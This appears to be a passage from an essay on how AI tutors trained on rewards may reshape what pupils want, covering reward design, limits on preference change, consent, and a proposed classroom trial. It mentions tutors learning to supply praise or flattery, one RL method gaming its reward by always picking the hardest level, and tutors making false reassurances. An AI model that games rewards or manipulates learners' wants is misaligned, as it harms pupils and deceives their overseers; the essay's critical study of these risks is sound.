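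*PEARL* (2026) uses simulated pupils who differ in what they know and how well they learn, and adds emotional support to the reward. Frustrated children do need support, but a language model scores it, and we have already seen how easily a tutor can learn to supply praise instead. Simulated pupils also have no long break from lessons, when a real pupil might miss the tutor. None of these rewards depends on what a pupil comes to want, so real pupils could come to crave praise without that craving ever having affected the training.

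Research of this kind is still fairly rare. Of the 88 tutoring studies that Adak and colleagues coded, 15 trained the tutor to teach, 34 measured some later result for the learner or the task, and few checked whether learning lasted.

### What a test score leaves out

If a developer solved the practical problems and trained a tutor directly on real exam scores, the tutor could raise them by drilling Ana on the kinds of question that usually come up, and she might be lost as soon as the wording changed. A broader exam would help with this, but it wouldn't show how the tutor got her to work. In Taipei, extra time seems to have accounted for most of the gain, though Chung and colleagues warn that they can't be sure it was the cause. If extra time does raise scores, a tutor trained on scores will learn to use whatever keeps pupils at their desks, which could be interesting problems, flattery,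 company or fear of failing. Ana could get the same mark in each case, even if one of these methods put her off maths for good.

Even a reward that experts write by hand can train the wrong behavior. When Chung and colleagues tried a standard reinforcement learning method on their own reward in simulation, it learned to pick the hardest level every time. They had to add a further penalty to stop it.

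A developer could also measure interest. *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) measured it while comparing several kinds of feedback. Explanations tailored to each student's errors did not detectably improve on generic ones. But a tutor that stepped in after every error, and asked questions until the student got to the right answer, improved learning on the skills practised. It also raised students' interest and reduced their frustration, although they spent nearly twice as long practising. This is encouraging, because the students in the Harvard physics classes had taken effort as a sign that they weren't learning. The students in this study may not have minded the extra effort because it ended in success each time.

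Interest is more useful as a test kept out of training, like the exam in Taipei, than as part of the reward. If it were part of the reward, the tutor would learn to raise pupils' scores on an interest questionnaire, perhaps by telling them how much they seem to love maths.

### Limiting the change

A developer can keep the tutor's existing reward but limit how much the tutor may change what a pupil wants. Micah Carroll and colleagues proposed this for recommender systems in 2022. They used records of past behaviour to predict how a new recommender would shift people's tastes, then penalised the recommender for shifts outside a range they considered safe. In simulations, this prevented some manipulation.

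Kanwal and Tran include a similar limit in their scheme, alongside the one on inner conflict. They measure the gap between what a person wants under the AI system and what she would want under some baseline:

Δ(t) = d(E[θₜ | system], E[θₜ | baseline])

Here θₜ is what she wants at time t, E is the average over the ways things might go, and d is a measure of distance. The gaps over the whole period must add up to no more than a budget B, and no single gap may exceed δ. For education, Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing the system with a human tutor. This seems better than comparing it with doing nothing, because a child's tastes change even without the software.

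However, the formula is harder on a lasting interest than on a craze, although a good teacher would usually prefer the lasting interest. Suppose we score Ana's liking for algebra each week from 0 to 10, with B at 50 and δ at 5. A craze that puts her 4 points above the baseline for ten weeks uses up 40 and passes. A steady interest that puts her 2 points above it for thirty weeks uses up 60 and fails. Kanwal and Tran also intend δ to limit the speed of change, but as written it limits the size of the gap from the baseline, however slowly that gap opened.

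Comparing averages can also hide the tutor's influence. If the tutor is as likely to raise Ana's liking by 3 points as to lower it by 3, the average doesn't move and the gap is zero. A developer could fix this by comparing the whole spread of outcomes, but no measure of distance shows which direction is better. An AI tutor that left Ana indifferent could break the limit if a human tutor would have got her interested, and it would be allowed to get her hooked on gold stars if the human tutor would have done so. Somebody has to decide what sort of human tutor to use as the baseline, and that is close to deciding what Ana should come to want.

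Kanwal and Tran also require later endorsement. At the end of the period, the person looks back with the preferences she has then, and her dissatisfaction must stay below a set level. Like the argument that she'll be glad we did it, this lets the tutor help shape the preferences used to judge it. Combining the two limits helps, because a tutor that can change Ana's preferences only a little has less influence over her verdict. But the developer must still choose when the period ends, and Ana may think differently at fifteen and at twenty.

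Another limit is that the system must not add to the factual errors that shape what someone wants. Kanwal and Tran found in earlier research that mistaken popular theories can shape students' educational preferences, and that correcting them changes those preferences. If Ana thinks people are born good or bad at maths, the tutor may correct her, but it mustn't call her a born mathematician. This is probably the easiest of the limits to enforce, since a tester can check what the tutor tells pupils against the evidence and would catch its "I am sure you can do this."

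The rest is far from working software. Kanwal and Tran offer a sketch with no experiments and leave others to choose the distance measure and all the numbers. A tutor also can't observe θ, so it has to infer what Ana wants from what she does. It might stay within its budget on everything the developer thought to measure and still make her fond of the tutor.

### Letting people set the aim

Limits of this kind leave the main decisions with the developer, but the people concerned could choose the aim instead. In *The feedback box*, Hugo (2026) asks who controls a system that shapes a learner through feedback, whether the people inside can inspect its rules, and whether its support ends once the learner can manage alone. Following R. S. Peters, Hugo adds that education requires the learner to be conscious of what she is trying to master. Ana can't be conscious of a project to make her like algebra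 if nobody has told her about it.

The school could give her and her parents a short statement before she starts. In it, the school might explain that the tutor will try to get her to attempt problems before looking at the answers, and to enjoy them. The tutor would do this by choosing puzzles and leaving her time to think, and would not try to make her want its praise or company. The developer could then use the statement in training, with a judge that marks down any conversation in which the tutor pursues some other aim. "A love of learning" would be too vague an aim, since almost anything the tutor did could count as promoting it.

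Ana also needs a way to refuse the attempt to make her like algebra. She would still have to learn it, because the school requires it, but she could use a plain version of the tutor that only explains and corrects. Her parents and her teacher could each refuse on her behalf. Requiring all three to agree would prevent some good changes, but Ana would lose little, since her teacher could still try to interest her in the ordinary way.

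Reversing a change is harder than refusing one. The firm can delete its record of what works on Ana and switch her to the plain version, but neither step removes a taste she has already acquired. Training her out of it would be another attempt to change what she wants, and would need separate consent. It would be better to start with a trial period. At half-term, the tutor could stop trying to interest her unless she asked it to continue. Her teacher should ask her whether she wants that, because a tutor she had grown fond of could easily influence her answer.

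Most families will probably accept whatever statement the firm drafts, as most people accept a default pension. The tutor may also fail to follow its statement. Someone outside has to check, because, as Hugo observes, people inside a system often can't see whether it is leading them towards independence or keeping them coming back.

### A test for Ana's class

Ana's class of thirty pupils is too small for a trial, because two groups of fifteen would often miss a difference as large as a full standard deviation. Suppose instead that twenty such classes take part, and researchers randomly assign 200 pupils to each of three groups. One group gets the full tutor, another gets the plain version, and the third has ordinary lessons. Groups of this size would usually reveal a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations. Comparing the two versions isolates the effect of deliberately trying to interest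 pupils, and the third group is meant to detect side effects of having a tutor at all.

Pupils and parents agree to take part knowing that some tutors will try to make algebra appealing, but not which pupils will have those tutors. The students in Taipei also gave informed consent without knowing who would get which sequence. Before the tutors arrive in September, each pupil has a free, unmarked half-hour. She can choose hard problems with the solutions printed on the back, easy problems on a program that praises every line, a chat with an AI tutor, or drawing. The researchers also ask her whether there is anything she would like to learn to enjoy.

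All the pupils lose access to the tutor in June. The following September, they get another free half-hour with the same choices. This test follows the design of the felt-tip pen experiment, but with a much longer gap.

The researchers then show half the pupils, chosen at random, a log of what their tutor or teacher tried to get them to like and how. Two weeks later, all the pupils choose again, and afterwards the other half see their logs too. The researchers ask every pupil why she made her choice and correct any false reasons, such as a belief that all vets use algebra daily. They also count the pupils who moved in each direction, so that gains and losses can't cancel out.

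The developer must not train on these choices, or the tutor will learn to get pupils to choose well in that half-hour. The test is also slow. The Taipei students sat their exam in June 2025, and the draft paper appeared in March 2026. A developer who retrains a tutor every few weeks would have replaced it many times by then, so somebody would have to test new versions regularly and keep each one unchanged during its test.

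Suppose the pupils with the full tutor choose the hard problems more often than the others, and keep choosing them after seeing the log. A paternalist would be satisfied, provided that liking algebra is good for the pupils. Someone who thinks influence must work through reasons would look at what the pupils said, and at whether those with false reasons reconsidered once they knew. On Callard's view, the best sign would be a pupil who left the solutions face down, as Jane would but Brad would not. Those who care most about trust and authority would check that the school and the parents had agreed to the aim, and that the log contained no lies. People who think an AI should leave wants alone could still object that software should not have tried to change them, but they would be objecting to a change that the pupils knew about and had kept.

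The pupils who saw the log might instead drop algebra while the rest carried on. That would suggest their interest had depended on not knowing how they got it, which would count heavily against the tutor on the views about reasons and trust. A paternalist might reply that the interest was doing them good until they were shown the log. A second check at Christmas would be worthwhile, because a teenager who has just learned that a program tried to change her may avoid algebra for a while out of annoyance.

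If the pupils were keen in June but no longer keen after the summer, Callard would have grounds to say that they never made the interest their own. The paternalist could argue for another year of tutoring, but the argument would be less convincing because the firm would be selling it.

The worst result would be more pupils choosing the praise or the chat. Nearly everyone would object, but the paternalist would have to explain what was bad about it even if the pupils said they were glad. Under a test based on what people want to want, the rise would be bad only if the pupils hadn't wished for it, and their answers from the first September would help show whether they had. If the same rise appeared with the plain version, it would also be bad news for those who want a tutor to leave wants alone, because switching off the attempt to interest pupils would not have been enough to achieve that.

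Finally, the three groups might choose alike. The effect could still be too small for the trial to detect, but parents who feared a large one could worry a little less. The paternalist would have one less reason to prefer the full tutor. If the log showed that the tutor had told Ana it was sure of her when it wasn't, her parents could still reasonably complain about the lie, even though it hadn't changed what she wants.
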